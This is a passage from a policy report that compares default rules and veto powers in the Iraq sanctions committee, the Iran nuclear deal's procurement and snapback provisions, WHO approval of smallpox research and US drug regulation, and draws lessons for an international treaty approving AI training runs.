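The Iraq office was also at fault. It alone handled at least 28 of the 70 contracts, under the exemptions described below, and it believed it had no authority to refuse a contract over price. In February 2001 it told the committee that no mission had formally complained about kickbacks, although it had already received written reports of them. Russian officials said they had heard only rumours of kickbacks. A British official said Britain weighed any hold against the need for the goods.

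Because the committee worked by consensus, a single member could stop an overpriced contract, but a general measure against kickbacks needed the agreement of all 15. In March 2001 the United States proposed telling governments and suppliers that kickbacks were illegal and that companies paying them would lose future contracts. French and Russian diplomats said they were waiting for instructions, and the committee never adopted the proposal.

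The committee also approved a price formula for Iraqi oil each month, which passed if no member objected within two days. Iraq proposed low prices so that buyers could afford to pay it an illegal surcharge on each barrel. From autumn 2001 the United States and Britain held the formula until the month was over, then approved it only if it matched market prices. This left buyers little margin for surcharges, and Iraq dropped them by about September 2002. But buyers also had to load oil before they knew its price. The two governments had in effect turned an unlimited hold into a conditional approval, without a committee vote authorising the condition.

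### From a list of harmless goods to a list of suspicious ones

Under pressure to reduce delays, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1284 in December 1999. It allowed the UN's Iraq office to approve goods on a "green list", such as food and basic medicine, without asking the committee, whose members learned of these approvals afterwards. But the amount on hold more than doubled between November 2000 and early 2002, most likely because the green list covered goods that members seldom disputed. Trucks, generators and telephone equipment still went to the committee, where any member could hold them for any reason.

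In May 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1409, which reversed the list so that only the goods on it needed the committee's review. The Goods Review List ran to 300 pages and covered items with a possible military use. Anything else needed only a check by UN officials. *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List*, an American government summary, explains that the committee still had to review listed items, which had to be "shown to be for civilian use only". The Council had annexed a first version of the list six months earlier, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme for Six Months* (2001).

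The UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Compendium of Procedures for the Processing of Applications* sets out the steps, as the Council revised them in December 2002:

1. The Iraq office had 10 working days to check and register an application.
2. Experts from the UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq and the International Atomic Energy Agency then had 10 working days to look for listed items. If they did not respond, the application counted as approved.
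3. If they found a listed item, the exporting government had 10 working days to submit new technical evidence and ask them to reconsider.
4. If the finding stood, the committee had 10 working days to approve the item, approve it with conditions, refuse it or ask for more information. Silence again meant approval.

If a member asked for information, the supplier had 90 days to send it. If the supplier missed that deadline, the application became inactive, and it lapsed after another 90 days. Once the answer arrived, the committee had 20 working days to decide. The experts and the committee had to explain adverse findings in writing. Goods in the same contract that were not on the list could go ahead. The exporting government could also ask for an assessment of the humanitarian effects of a refusal, so the committee might have to consider the harm from delay as well as the military risk.

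Unlisted goods with complete paperwork would therefore clear review in at most 20 working days. The old limits were two and seven days, but under them an objection could delay a contract for years.

### After July 2002

The new procedure began on 15 July 2002. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme announced that week that it first had to sort the contracts already on hold. It returned those containing goods on older UN lists of dual-use items to the governments that had submitted them, and those governments could apply again. It put the rest through the new review.

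A contract for two gas turbines for the Dibis power plant, worth $80 million, had been on hold since December 2000. In October 2002, after the supplier sent more technical information, the experts found that the contract included nothing on the list, and the UN Office of the Iraq Programme approved it. The contract had been on hold for about 22 months, and its review under the new procedure took a little over three months.

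By the end of July the Iraq office counted 1,480 contracts on hold, down from 2,093 in March, but Iraq still claimed that the United States and Britain were blocking more than 2,000, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The count of holds is a poor measure of the reform, because returning a contract to its government removed it from the total without sending any goods to Iraq. Darko Mocibob, who worked in the Iraq office, told the Volcker inquiry that many contracts did come off hold after the change. The turbine contract supports his account, but it is a single case.

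Other changes make it harder to measure the effect on supplies. An approved supplier could be paid only if the UN account had enough money, and oil revenue fluctuated sharply. According to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, Iraq exported 4.4 million barrels in the week ending 9 August, about half the previous week's total, and 9.8 million in the week ending 4 October. The dispute over surcharges ended during the same months. Revenue shortfalls were still on the committee's agenda that year, according to the UN Security Council (2003). Weapons inspectors returned in November, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, so the new procedure ran in normal conditions for only about eight months.

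### Who may object, on what grounds and for how long

The two reforms changed different parts of the review.

| | Rules of 1996 | After Resolution 1284 | After Resolution 1409, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop goods | Any one member | Any one member, except for green-list goods | Experts first, then the committee for listed goods |
| On what grounds | Any | Any | A listed item |
| For how long | No limit | No limit | Fixed periods, plus up to 180 days for the supplier to answer questions |

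Much of the backlog arose because a single member could hold a contract. If a hold had needed two members, most American holds would have failed unless Britain or another state joined them. A threshold of two, still far below a majority, would have put pressure on Washington to share its reasons. But it would also have let through dangerous goods that only American agencies had the staff to recognise. The reforms of 1999 and 2002 never raised the threshold. The committee still judged listed items under its existing procedures, and one member could still stop the review period from running by asking a question. The rules do not specify whether a member could ask a second question after receiving an answer.

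The change in grounds probably did the most to help ordinary goods through. The experts cleared the turbines because nothing in them matched the list, regardless of what a member state might have suspected. Suppliers had previously had to reassure the member that placed the hold. After the change, goods passed unless the experts found a match with the list, and only then did the supplier have to show civilian use.

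But a narrow list leaves out dangers its drafters did not have in mind. Under the new rules, an overpriced contract for school desks would not reach the committee, because it contained nothing of military use. Similarly, a council that could object to training runs only on listed grounds might have to ignore fraud in an application, or poor protection against theft, unless the list included them.

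The effect of the time limits is the hardest to isolate, because the Council introduced them together with the Goods Review List. On their own, they might have backfired, since a member that could hold contracts for any reason, but only for ten days, could refuse them when the time ran out. The deadlines worked better alongside limited grounds and written explanations, which made refusal harder to justify.

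Part of the political dispute moved from individual contracts to the contents of the list. In December 2002 the Council changed the list's chemical, biological and missile sections through Resolution 1454, with Russia and Syria abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme* (2002). Under the new rules, the Iraq office would estimate normal civilian consumption of some medicines and chemicals and approve purchases up to that level, while larger orders went to the committee. FLOP thresholds for training runs similarly reserve review for unusually large amounts of computation, which is harmless in most uses.

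The Iraq list could be specific because weapons inspectors had been monitoring dual-use imports since 1996 and knew which equipment a weapons programme needed. Reviewers of training runs have no comparable experience and no agreed tests to base a list of dangerous abilities on.

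## The Iran nuclear deal: what followed when the Security Council did nothing

Under the Iraq sanctions, one Security Council member could hold up a sale for years. The rules that the Council wrote for Iran in 2015 set fixed deadlines and specified what would happen if the Council had not decided by then. Without a decision, a nuclear sale that a group of governments had recommended could go ahead, and a complaint that Iran was breaking its commitments would bring back UN sanctions.

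Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, several of which imposed sanctions. In July 2015 Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States to limit the programme in return for sanctions relief, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Six days later the Council endorsed the agreement in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which contains both default rules. The old sanctions lapsed in January 2016, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had taken the first agreed steps.

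### How one sale passed review

Iran could still buy nuclear equipment, but a state needed the Security Council's prior approval to sell it anything on two international lists, one of nuclear items and one of dual-use goods. The state also needed approval to provide related services, such as training or finance, or to let Iran acquire a stake in a uranium mine on the state's territory. To sell some equipment for light-water reactors, the usual type in power stations, the state only had to notify the Council.

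The deal's Joint Commission examined the proposals. Iran and the six other governments sat on it, and their Procurement Working Group did the daily work. An EU official coordinated the group but had no vote on sales.

Suppose that in 2017 a Spanish manufacturer wanted to sell a listed machine tool to an Iranian car factory. Companies could not apply themselves, so the Spanish government would have sent a proposal to the Council. The proposal had to describe the tool, identify the seller and the buyer, and say where and how the factory would use it. Spain also needed a certificate of use signed by an Iranian ministry, and the right to check the tool in Iran afterwards. It could send the export licence number, the contract date and the transport details later, as long as they arrived before the tool was shipped. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) warned that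 incomplete proposals would "likely be denied".

*Annex IV* of the deal, which covers the Joint Commission and was published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets the working group's deadlines and voting rule. Each of the seven governments had 20 working days to approve or reject the sale, and any of them could ask for ten more. The recommendation was positive as soon as all seven approved. It was also positive if none had rejected the sale by the end of the thirtieth working day, so a government that did not respond in effect approved it.

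One refusal was usually enough to stop a proposed sale. Any two participants could take a refused proposal to the full Joint Commission, which had ten working days to decide, but it decided by consensus, so the government that had refused would have to change its mind. That government was supposed to share relevant information about its refusal, but it did not have to prove that the sale would breach the deal. Iran also had a vote, though it had little reason to refuse its own purchases.

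The Council then had five working days to reject the recommendation by resolution, which took nine of the 15 votes and no veto. Under the UN Security Council's *Security Council tasks under Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016), a member that asked for such a vote was expected to explain why. If the Council did nothing, the recommendation stood, so the sale of the machine tool was approved if the working group had recommended it and refused if the group had advised against it. The outcome of an application to mine the seabed similarly depends on what the experts recommend.

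The process could take at most 40 working days after the working group received a complete proposal, or 50 if the Joint Commission reviewed a refusal. The Spanish company would have had an answer within about ten weeks.

### Fifty-two proposals in eight years

Vanessa Frazier, the diplomat who oversaw the resolution for the Council, wrote in *Seventeenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2024) that five states had submitted 52 proposals between January 2016 and June 2024. Of these, 37 were approved, 5 were not, and 10 were withdrawn. Excluding withdrawals, the refusal rate was 12%. This rate could understate objections, because a government that heard refusal was likely could withdraw its proposal first.

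The average proposal took 50 calendar days. That is about as long as a case that used the full extension, which took 30 working days in the working group and five in the Council, or 49 calendar days. Participants may have routinely asked for the extra ten days, or often let the period run out without answering, but the average doesn't show which.

The working group had little to do after its first few years. A report circulated by the UN Security Council (2017) counted ten proposals under review, and the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2018) counted 13 for the six months to June 2018. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions, which gave companies a reason to avoid Iran regardless of the working group's view. The JCPOA Joint Commission's 2025 report noted that the group had by then met 99 times and had nothing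 to review.

The record is fair evidence that seven rival governments, each able to refuse any sale, can decide on time and approve most of the applications they review. But they had few applications to review. They handled 52 in eight years and could examine each one closely, while the Iraq committee had thousands to read.

When the United States left the deal in May 2018, it also lost the power to stop a listed sale by rejecting it in the working group. After that, it could only ask the Council for a resolution against the sale, which Russia or China could veto.

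### What a veto can protect

The "snapback" rule dealt with a different problem, which was that Russia or China could veto a resolution to restore sanctions if Iran cheated. The negotiators avoided this by changing the question the Council would vote on.

Under paragraph 11 of the resolution, any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submitted a draft within ten days, the Council's president had to submit one. If the Council did not adopt it, the six old resolutions applied again from midnight after the thirtieth day.

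Russia could vote for a resolution to ignore a complaint but could not make it pass, and vetoing it would have brought the sanctions back. FDD (2020), an American advocacy think tank, pointed out that any permanent member could veto such a resolution, and the sanctions would then return. A permanent member that complained could therefore be sure that the sanctions would return. Germany, which has no veto, would have needed one permanent member to vote no, or seven of the 15 members to abstain or vote no.

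A veto stops the Council from adopting a resolution, so it can only preserve whatever happens without one.

| Question before the Council | Result of a veto, or of no decision | Whom the veto helps |
|---|---|---|
| Impose new sanctions on Iran? | No new sanctions | Iran |
| Reject a sale that the working group has recommended? | Sale goes ahead | Seller and buyer |
| Keep sanctions lifted after a complaint? | Sanctions return | Complaining state |

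For the same reason, a single American or Chinese veto could cancel a pause under MIRI's November draft, which lets training continue unless an order to stop it remains in force.

The snapback rule put almost no burden on the complaining state, which had to believe that Iran was in serious breach but did not have to convince anyone else. Iran's defenders had to find nine votes and avoid a veto. A government could misuse this power, and the main restraint was that using it might end the deal, since Iran had stated that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. The complaining state could also use the 30 days to bargain, because it could call off the process in that time by telling the Council that the issue was resolved.

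The rule was to expire with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025, and the Council would then stop considering Iran's nuclear program, unless the old sanctions had already returned.

### The American attempt in 2020

The United States was the first government to try the snapback rule, although it had already left the deal. In August 2020 it asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire. Only two of the 15 members voted in favour, according to a memo published by Just Security (2020). Six days later the United States announced that it was triggering snapback.

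American lawyers argued that Resolution 2231 names the United States as a participant, and that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change a right under the resolution. The United Nations (2020) circulated their argument to members. The text gave it some support, because paragraph 10 does name the United States and the resolution has no procedure for removing a participant. Most other members held that a country that had left the deal could not complain about another country's compliance. The UN continued to treat the sanctions as lifted for five more years.

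The resolution set a default outcome for 30 days after a valid complaint but did not specify who would decide whether a complaint was valid, and in 2020 that omission mattered more than the default.

### Thirty days in 2025

Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal in February 2021. It argued that the American withdrawal and Europe's failure to deliver the promised economic relief entitled it to do so. The IAEA reported that by 2025 Iran had enriched uranium up to 60%, against the deal's limit of 3.67%, and that its stockpile was nearly 50 times the permitted 202.8 kilograms. Israel and Iran fought for 12 days in June 2025, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors.

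On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and Britain notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance (United Nations, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)*, 2025). The 30 days would end on 27 September, three weeks before the resolution expired. If they had waited until October, the resolution would have expired before the 30 days ended.

On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution, reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of the sanctions relief, which failed by the same count. Both drafts were five votes short, so the Western members did not need their vetoes. But a British veto alone would have blocked either draft, even if the other 14 members had supported it.

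The six old resolutions applied again from the end of 27 September, as a United Nations official later told the Council. Three governments had said they believed Iran was in significant non-performance, and the Council had failed to adopt a resolution. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) wrongly described the Council itself as having determined the non-performance.

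The return of the sanctions also closed the procurement channel, under paragraph 12, so a state could no longer get a sale approved because no one objected. The sanctions did not apply retroactively to contracts signed before they returned, as long as the contracts complied with the deal.

### Was the complaint valid?

Russia, China and Iran refused to accept the result. In a joint letter of 2 September 2025 they called the European action "legally and procedurally flawed" and urged the Council to treat it as void.

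Opponents argued that Britain, France and Germany had no standing to complain about Iran's breaches of the deal because they had broken their own commitments under it, and that the three had also skipped a required step. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), Russia argued that the process had to begin with the deal's own dispute procedure, and that the participants had never agreed to start it. The Europeans replied that they had started it on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this the same day.

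The wording of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans on the second point. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to settle disputes through the deal's procedures, and paragraph 11 requires only a notification by a participant. Russia's case rests mostly on the deal itself, which the resolution endorses and attaches. The argument about the Europeans' own conduct is harder to dismiss, because many legal systems restrict a party that complains of a breach while in breach itself, but the resolution does not make good conduct a condition for notification.

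No court or panel had the job of deciding whether the old resolutions applied again. The UN's staff notified member states that they did, a step the staff had not taken in 2020, and Iran objected the same day. On 18 October Russia, China and Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule and the matter was closed. Since then the two sides have disagreed about which resolutions are in force.

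### Sanctions without a committee

The old sanctions came with a committee of Council members to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Both were formally restored, but by September 2026 the Council's members had still not agreed who would chair their committees, so the Iran committee had no chair and could not work. Russia and China had rejected all eight experts that the UN proposed for the panel in April, diplomats told The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi.

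On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council over its nuclear obligations. The next day Russia and China opposed a push to revive the UN's Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026). A week later the United States asked the Council to renew the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel would end unless the Council renewed it, and either Russia or China could still veto renewal, so the draft failed.

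On 27 October the Council split the same way over whether to hold a meeting on Iran's nuclear material, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). This time the 11 votes were enough for the meeting to go ahead, because adopting an agenda is a procedural matter, which permanent members cannot veto.

The American representative said after the September vote that the Council had lost its main source of impartial evidence on violations. Britain's ambassador, quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), said the sanctions were still "binding on each and every UN member state". Russia's envoy called the committee illegitimate and denied that the old resolutions had come back, Iran's Mehr News Agency reported. The dispute continued into December. In a letter dated 2 December, Iran rejected a new UN report on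 resolution 2231 because it considered the resolution expired, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

### The rule on paper and in practice

Formally, the snapback rule did what its drafters wanted. Three governments restored six resolutions without proving their case or winning a vote, against the wishes of two permanent members. Without the rule, UN sanctions relief would have become permanent on 18 October 2025, and any new sanctions would have needed Russian and Chinese consent. Governments that accept the sanctions' return now have a UN legal basis for stopping cargoes and freezing assets.

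The sanctions depend on governments to enforce them, and two of the most important governments say the sanctions do not exist. Britain has accused Russia of helping Iran to evade them. The Council has no working committee to settle borderline cases and no experts to report on who is trading in banned goods.

The rule also failed to bring Iran back into compliance. In October 2026 the IAEA still could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and its inspectors were working at only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power station. The rule is not entirely to blame, since the inspectors had left because of the war, two months before the European complaint. The 30-day deadline seems to have had some effect on diplomacy. Talks intensified in August and September 2025 but, according to the UN's December report, failed to find terms acceptable to everyone. The threat of sanctions may also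 have restrained Iran in earlier years, but nobody can observe what Iran would have done without that threat.

A treaty on AI training could copy the snapback rule by making approvals temporary. For example, a council could approve a long training run for 30 days at a time, with each approval lapsing unless the council voted to renew it. No member could then use a veto to keep a dangerous run going, though any member with a veto could end a safe one. Someone would still have to stop the run when its approval lapsed. If that were left to the government whose company was training the model, and that government thought the council had misread the treaty, it could do what Russia and China did and act as if the approval had never lapsed. The jointly held keys that Finke describes would make the rule harder to ignore, because the government would need the other members' cooperation to continue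 the run.

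## Smallpox research: experiments that need WHO approval

Scientists who want to experiment on live smallpox virus must first get approval from the World Health Organization (WHO). The rules set no deadline after which an experiment may go ahead, whereas exporters to Iraq and Iran could sometimes win approval because nobody objected in time.

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). Vaccination ended the disease, and WHO declared it eradicated in 1980. The last person to die of it, in 1978, was a photographer at the University of Birmingham who apparently caught it from a laboratory in the building where she worked. Other laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two official collections remained. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention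 (CDC) keeps one in Atlanta, and a Russian state laboratory known as VECTOR keeps the other in Koltsovo, Siberia.

### A temporary stay without an end date

In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, called for the destruction of both collections in June 1999. As the date approached, five of WHO's nine expert advisers wanted to keep to it, two wanted to destroy the virus later, and two wanted to retain it, WHO reported. In April 1999 the US government decided to keep its samples, and Russia also opposed destruction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Refuses to Destroy Its Rare Smallpox Stocks*. WHO could not destroy either collection without the help of the country that held it.

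In May 1999 the Assembly agreed to let the two laboratories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. It also asked for a group of experts to determine what research, if any, scientists had to finish before governments could agree on a date for destruction. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000) summarises these terms. The experts became the WHO Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (variola is the smallpox virus's scientific name). At its first meeting, in December 1999, the committee recommended reading the DNA of more strains and developing new tests and antiviral drugs. It expected the work to be complete by the end of 2002, according to the same document.

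The laboratories did not finish in time, and in 2002 the Assembly extended its permission without setting a new end date. Under the 1999 terms, permission would have expired if the Assembly had done nothing. Since 2002, the laboratories have been allowed to keep the virus until governments agree on a date, so any failure to agree favors the governments that want to keep it. In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed that the laboratories should destroy the virus but again set no date, as WHO later reported. In 2024 it endorsed continued retention, and it plans to review the matter in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

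The default for a single experiment is the opposite. If WHO does not approve it, the laboratory may not start.

### From proposal to approval

Only the two laboratories may hold live variola, so only they apply for approval. Universities and drug companies work through them. In 2021, for example, the CDC tested antibodies from Vanderbilt University and two companies.

The laboratory has to explain what it wants to learn and why it needs live variola rather than a related virus or a harmless substitute. The Assembly has limited research to work that is essential for public health, and it wants approved projects to have a definite aim and an end. Committee members review the proposal and vote on a recommendation, and WHO makes the final decision. On paper, the laboratory carries both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion.

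WHO (2022) published an unusually full account of a CDC study that tested whether mice with human immune cells could be used to model smallpox in people. WHO approved part of the project in 2019 and the rest in 2020. The researchers infected the mice and gave some of them the antiviral drug tecovirimat. Every untreated mouse died. The drug fully protected the mice only if treatment began on the day of infection. Half of the mice treated later died.

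In November 2021 the CDC asked the committee to let it repeat the experiment with a longer course of treatment or with another kind of mouse. Members were generally in favour. The CDC sent a written amendment after the meeting, and all seven members who reviewed it voted yes. WHO approved it in December, at most eight weeks after the meeting.

A new project can take longer, because the committee normally meets once a year. It met around the end of October 2019, and WHO approved the Russian projects in November and the American ones in December. A laboratory that missed the meeting might have to wait most of a year unless members agreed to review its proposal by correspondence, as they did with the mouse amendment.

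A laboratory cannot treat silence from WHO as permission at any stage. VECTOR resumed work with live virus in 2021 only after WHO had approved the projects that VECTOR proposed the previous November. Approval also does not last indefinitely. The committee reviews every project each year, and when the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the work, both laboratories had to ask the committee to endorse continuing projects that WHO had already approved.

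The reviewers have close ties to the applicants. Each laboratory has a representative on the committee, and the members listed by WHO include the retired head of the CDC division that studies the most dangerous pathogens. The members who know the work best are the least independent of the applicants. But few scientists have worked with live variola, so a committee with no ties to either laboratory would lack much of the relevant experience.

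### The conditions

Approval covers work at the two sites only. WHO inspects each one every two years, and both report annually on their collections and their work with the virus. In 2021 the CDC counted 28 uses of live variola, 25 of them in work on antibodies. When one of its freezers failed that April, staff moved the samples to another freezer and informed WHO in writing. American chemical regulators attach similar conditions when they let a company start making a new substance.

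WHO has sometimes given inconsistent inspection dates. In a report for a meeting in January 2024, it dated the latest inspections to May 2023 at the CDC and October 2023 at VECTOR. A year later, it gave the dates as May 2024 for the CDC and September 2023 for VECTOR. Both times, WHO reported that inspectors had found the sites satisfactory, but a government checking that inspections happened on schedule would have to ask which dates were right.

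WHO also restricts variola's DNA, since a laboratory with the complete genome would not need a sample of the virus to recreate it. Under its recommendations, no laboratory outside the two sites may hold more than 20% of the genome, and no one may synthesise the whole genome or a live variola virus. Governments and scientists have to put these recommendations into effect themselves.

### Many approvals and one reversal

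WHO does not appear to publish a total of approvals and refusals, but reports from individual years suggest that it usually approves proposals. At the 2021 meeting, the committee endorsed continuing all 12 existing projects, seven at the CDC and five at VECTOR. The only sign of resistance is the mouse study, which WHO at first approved only in part. In 2014, according to WHO, every proposal for live-virus research that the committee's scientific subcommittee had approved for the previous year was a request to extend an existing project.

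A low refusal rate could mean that the laboratories propose only what they expect the committee to accept, or that the committee applies its test loosely. The committee's record on vaccines and diagnostic tests supports the second explanation. By 2021 it had twice formally advised that scientists no longer needed live variola to develop either, yet six of the 12 projects it endorsed that year were for vaccines or tests. The laboratories explained that they used live virus only at the last stage, after working with related viruses, which may be a good reason.

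Critics had noticed the trend earlier. People's Health Movement and two other groups said in their joint *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that a major review in 2011 had effectively concluded that the research programme was nearing its end. They complained that the number of active projects was rising when it should have been falling towards zero.

The committee made its most disputed recommendation in November 2004. Walgate's *Gene manipulation for variola?* reported that the committee had voted to let the two laboratories insert a gene for a green fluorescent protein into variola, so that scientists could automate the search for drugs against the virus. Nobody had previously been allowed to genetically engineer the virus. According to California Healthline's *WHO Committee Recommends Allowing Genetic Manipulation of Smallpox Virus*, officials said that the gene would not make the virus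 more virulent and that the vote was only the first step in what could be a lengthy process.

The vote produced one of at least seven recommendations. Another, which Miller described in *7 recommendations on smallpox*, would let laboratories around the world work with fragments of variola DNA up to 20% of the genome. Miller wrote the following month that the committee had tried to keep the full list from the public even after someone leaked the marker gene decision.

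Governments and campaign groups objected, and in May 2007 the Assembly banned genetic engineering of the virus, according to Lim's *WHA agrees on “major review” of smallpox virus research* (2007). The Third World Network, the campaign group that published Lim's account, understands the ban to also cover other viruses that carry smallpox genes. The experts had found the experiment acceptable, and governments overruled them two and a half years later. The critics could take the question to a body in which every member state had a voice, so they did not have to win the scientific argument within the committee.

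At its 26th meeting, in November 2024, the committee considered proposals for mRNA vaccines against smallpox and related diseases. It recommended that both laboratories keep developing antiviral drugs and that work on rapid tests use as little live virus as possible. This is the latest meeting for which WHO's website lists a report.

### What holds the two governments to the rules

The Assembly's resolutions carry no penalties. If the CDC or VECTOR ran an unapproved experiment, WHO could complain, and other governments could raise the matter at the next Assembly. American law punishes unauthorised possession of variola with at least 25 years in prison, but it exempts work under the authority of the US health secretary. The CDC, the US laboratory that WHO supervises, is part of the secretary's department, so the penalty does not apply to it.

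The United States tested the arrangement when it completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, after ending its funding and recalling its staff (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). It had previously helped fund the committee's work through WHO (US government notice, *Notification of an Expansion to the Cooperative Agreement Award*). A letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine warned that the withdrawal raised biosafety and biosecurity risks for Americans.

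Three months later, from 27 April to 1 May, the CDC let WHO's inspectors into its smallpox laboratories (WHO 2026). The visit is good evidence that a host government may keep cooperating even after it has left the organisation. But the United States gave up little by allowing it, and gained some grounds to expect the same of Russia, where WHO inspected VECTOR in November 2025. Cooperation would be harder if WHO refused an experiment that an American agency badly wanted, and neither host government seems to have faced such a refusal since the 2007 ban.

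The rules also work only for samples of the virus that people know about. Asher reports that six forgotten samples turned up in an American laboratory, and nobody knows whether others exist.

### Horsepox: the same technique, a different virus

In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had made live horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is a relative of variola that is not known to cause serious illness in people. Noyce and Evans worked at the University of Alberta in Canada, and Lederman ran Tonix, the American company that paid for the research and hoped to turn the virus into a safer smallpox vaccine. The work reportedly cost about $100,000.

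The team did not need the committee's approval, because the rules cover variola and its DNA, and horsepox is a different virus. Evans described the work to the committee in November 2016, after the team had made the virus. Making variola in the same way would have broken WHO's recommendations.

Biosecurity specialists, including Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University, argued that the paper made it easier for others to recreate smallpox. Koblentz also doubted the need for the vaccine, since manufacturers already had a modern one with few side effects. Evans replied that scientists had long suspected such a synthesis was possible, and that governments would take the danger seriously only once someone had done it. The journal's committee for research with possible harmful uses decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

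Evans had a point about the warning signs. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* describes how WHO convened an independent group in 2015 to study what synthetic biology meant for smallpox. But a demonstration helps people who want to copy it as well as people who want to prevent it. The critics objected to the spread of the method, so they did not need to show that horsepox itself was dangerous. A rule about one virus could not cover the method.

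WHO does not seem to have changed its approval rule in response. In the report for its January 2024 meeting, it cited the January 2016 version of its DNA recommendations, which predates the horsepox paper by two years. In 2024 the Assembly urged governments to strengthen their laws on laboratory safety, and WHO published guidance on biosecurity that covers the genetic engineering of some pathogens. Both leave the decision to national governments, and neither requires scientists to ask WHO before synthesising a relative of smallpox.

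Meanwhile the technique became faster. On 4 February 2020 scientists in Switzerland received DNA fragments of the virus that causes COVID-19, and eight days later they had assembled the virus, before Switzerland confirmed its first case. The smallpox committee discussed this in 2021 and saw risks but also benefits, because laboratories could begin work on tests and vaccines without waiting for a sample. It also recommended publishing the genome sequences of all variola strains in the two collections. Published sequences help scientists design tests and spot drug resistance, but they make it harder to control smallpox by controlling the samples.

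A FLOP threshold has a similar gap, because a company could develop a more efficient training method on runs too small to need review. MIRI's drafts would ban such research. WHO never tried to impose an equivalent ban on synthesising viruses, and such a ban would have stopped much useful medicine.

### Why refusing by default costs little here

Affirmative approval suits smallpox research partly because few people want to do it. Only two laboratories apply, with about a dozen projects between them, so the reviewers can read everything. Nobody has smallpox, so starting an experiment six months late seldom harms a patient, and the laboratories don't compete for a market. But an escaped virus could cause a pandemic, because routine vaccination stopped decades ago. In the earlier inequality, D is small and H is very large, so refusal is the better default even if p, the chance that an experiment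 the reviewers haven't decided on is dangerous, is tiny.

Delaying smallpox research can do harm. Mpox, a related disease, caused more than 124,000 laboratory-confirmed cases in 128 countries between 2022 and 2024, and doctors fought it with vaccines and drugs developed for smallpox. Member states told the Assembly in 2024 that variola research had brought public health benefits in those emergencies. If the committee had held up that research for years, people with mpox might have suffered as a result, although nobody in 1999 could have estimated how much.

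Reviewers of AI training runs would also have few applications if they looked only at the largest runs, though they would have many more at MIRI's lower threshold. Even a short queue would be a problem for developers, because a delay that would hardly affect a smallpox laboratory could make an AI developer lose its lead.

WHO also had an advantage that an AI treaty would lack. Almost everyone outside the two laboratories had given up the virus before the approval rule existed, so they lost nothing when it was introduced. A government that joined an AI treaty would be asking its own companies to stop work already under way and wait for permission.

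Smallpox experiments may be a closer parallel to particular kinds of training. Few legitimate developers need to train a model on data about how to make viruses spread more easily, and those who do could plan the work months ahead. A reviewer could require explicit approval for such runs, whatever their size, with little burden on other developers. Smallpox reviewers can tell variola from other viruses by its DNA, but an AI reviewer would have to recognise a dangerous dataset from the applicant's description or inspect the data.

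## US medicines and chemicals: two laws that stopped treating silence as consent

WHO's rule for smallpox experiments has always required approval, so its record cannot show what happens when a government stops treating silence as consent. The United States made that change for medicines in 1962 and for industrial chemicals in 2016. Before each change, a company could start selling if the government did not respond in time, and afterwards it had to wait for a decision. A single national agency reviews each kind of product, without a council vote, so the two cases are good evidence about slow reviewers but not about divided ones.

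### Sixty days for a new drug

The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) banned companies from selling a new drug across state lines until an application for it had taken effect. The application had to include full reports of any tests of the drug's safety, along with its ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. It took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), postponed the date by writing to the company. The Secretary could postpone it to no later than 180 days after filing.

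To stop a drug for longer, officials had to offer the company a hearing and then issue an order refusing the application. The Act required them to refuse, even without proof that the drug was dangerous, if the tests failed to show that it was safe or if they had too little information to tell. The company therefore carried the burden of persuasion, even though its application took effect if officials did nothing.

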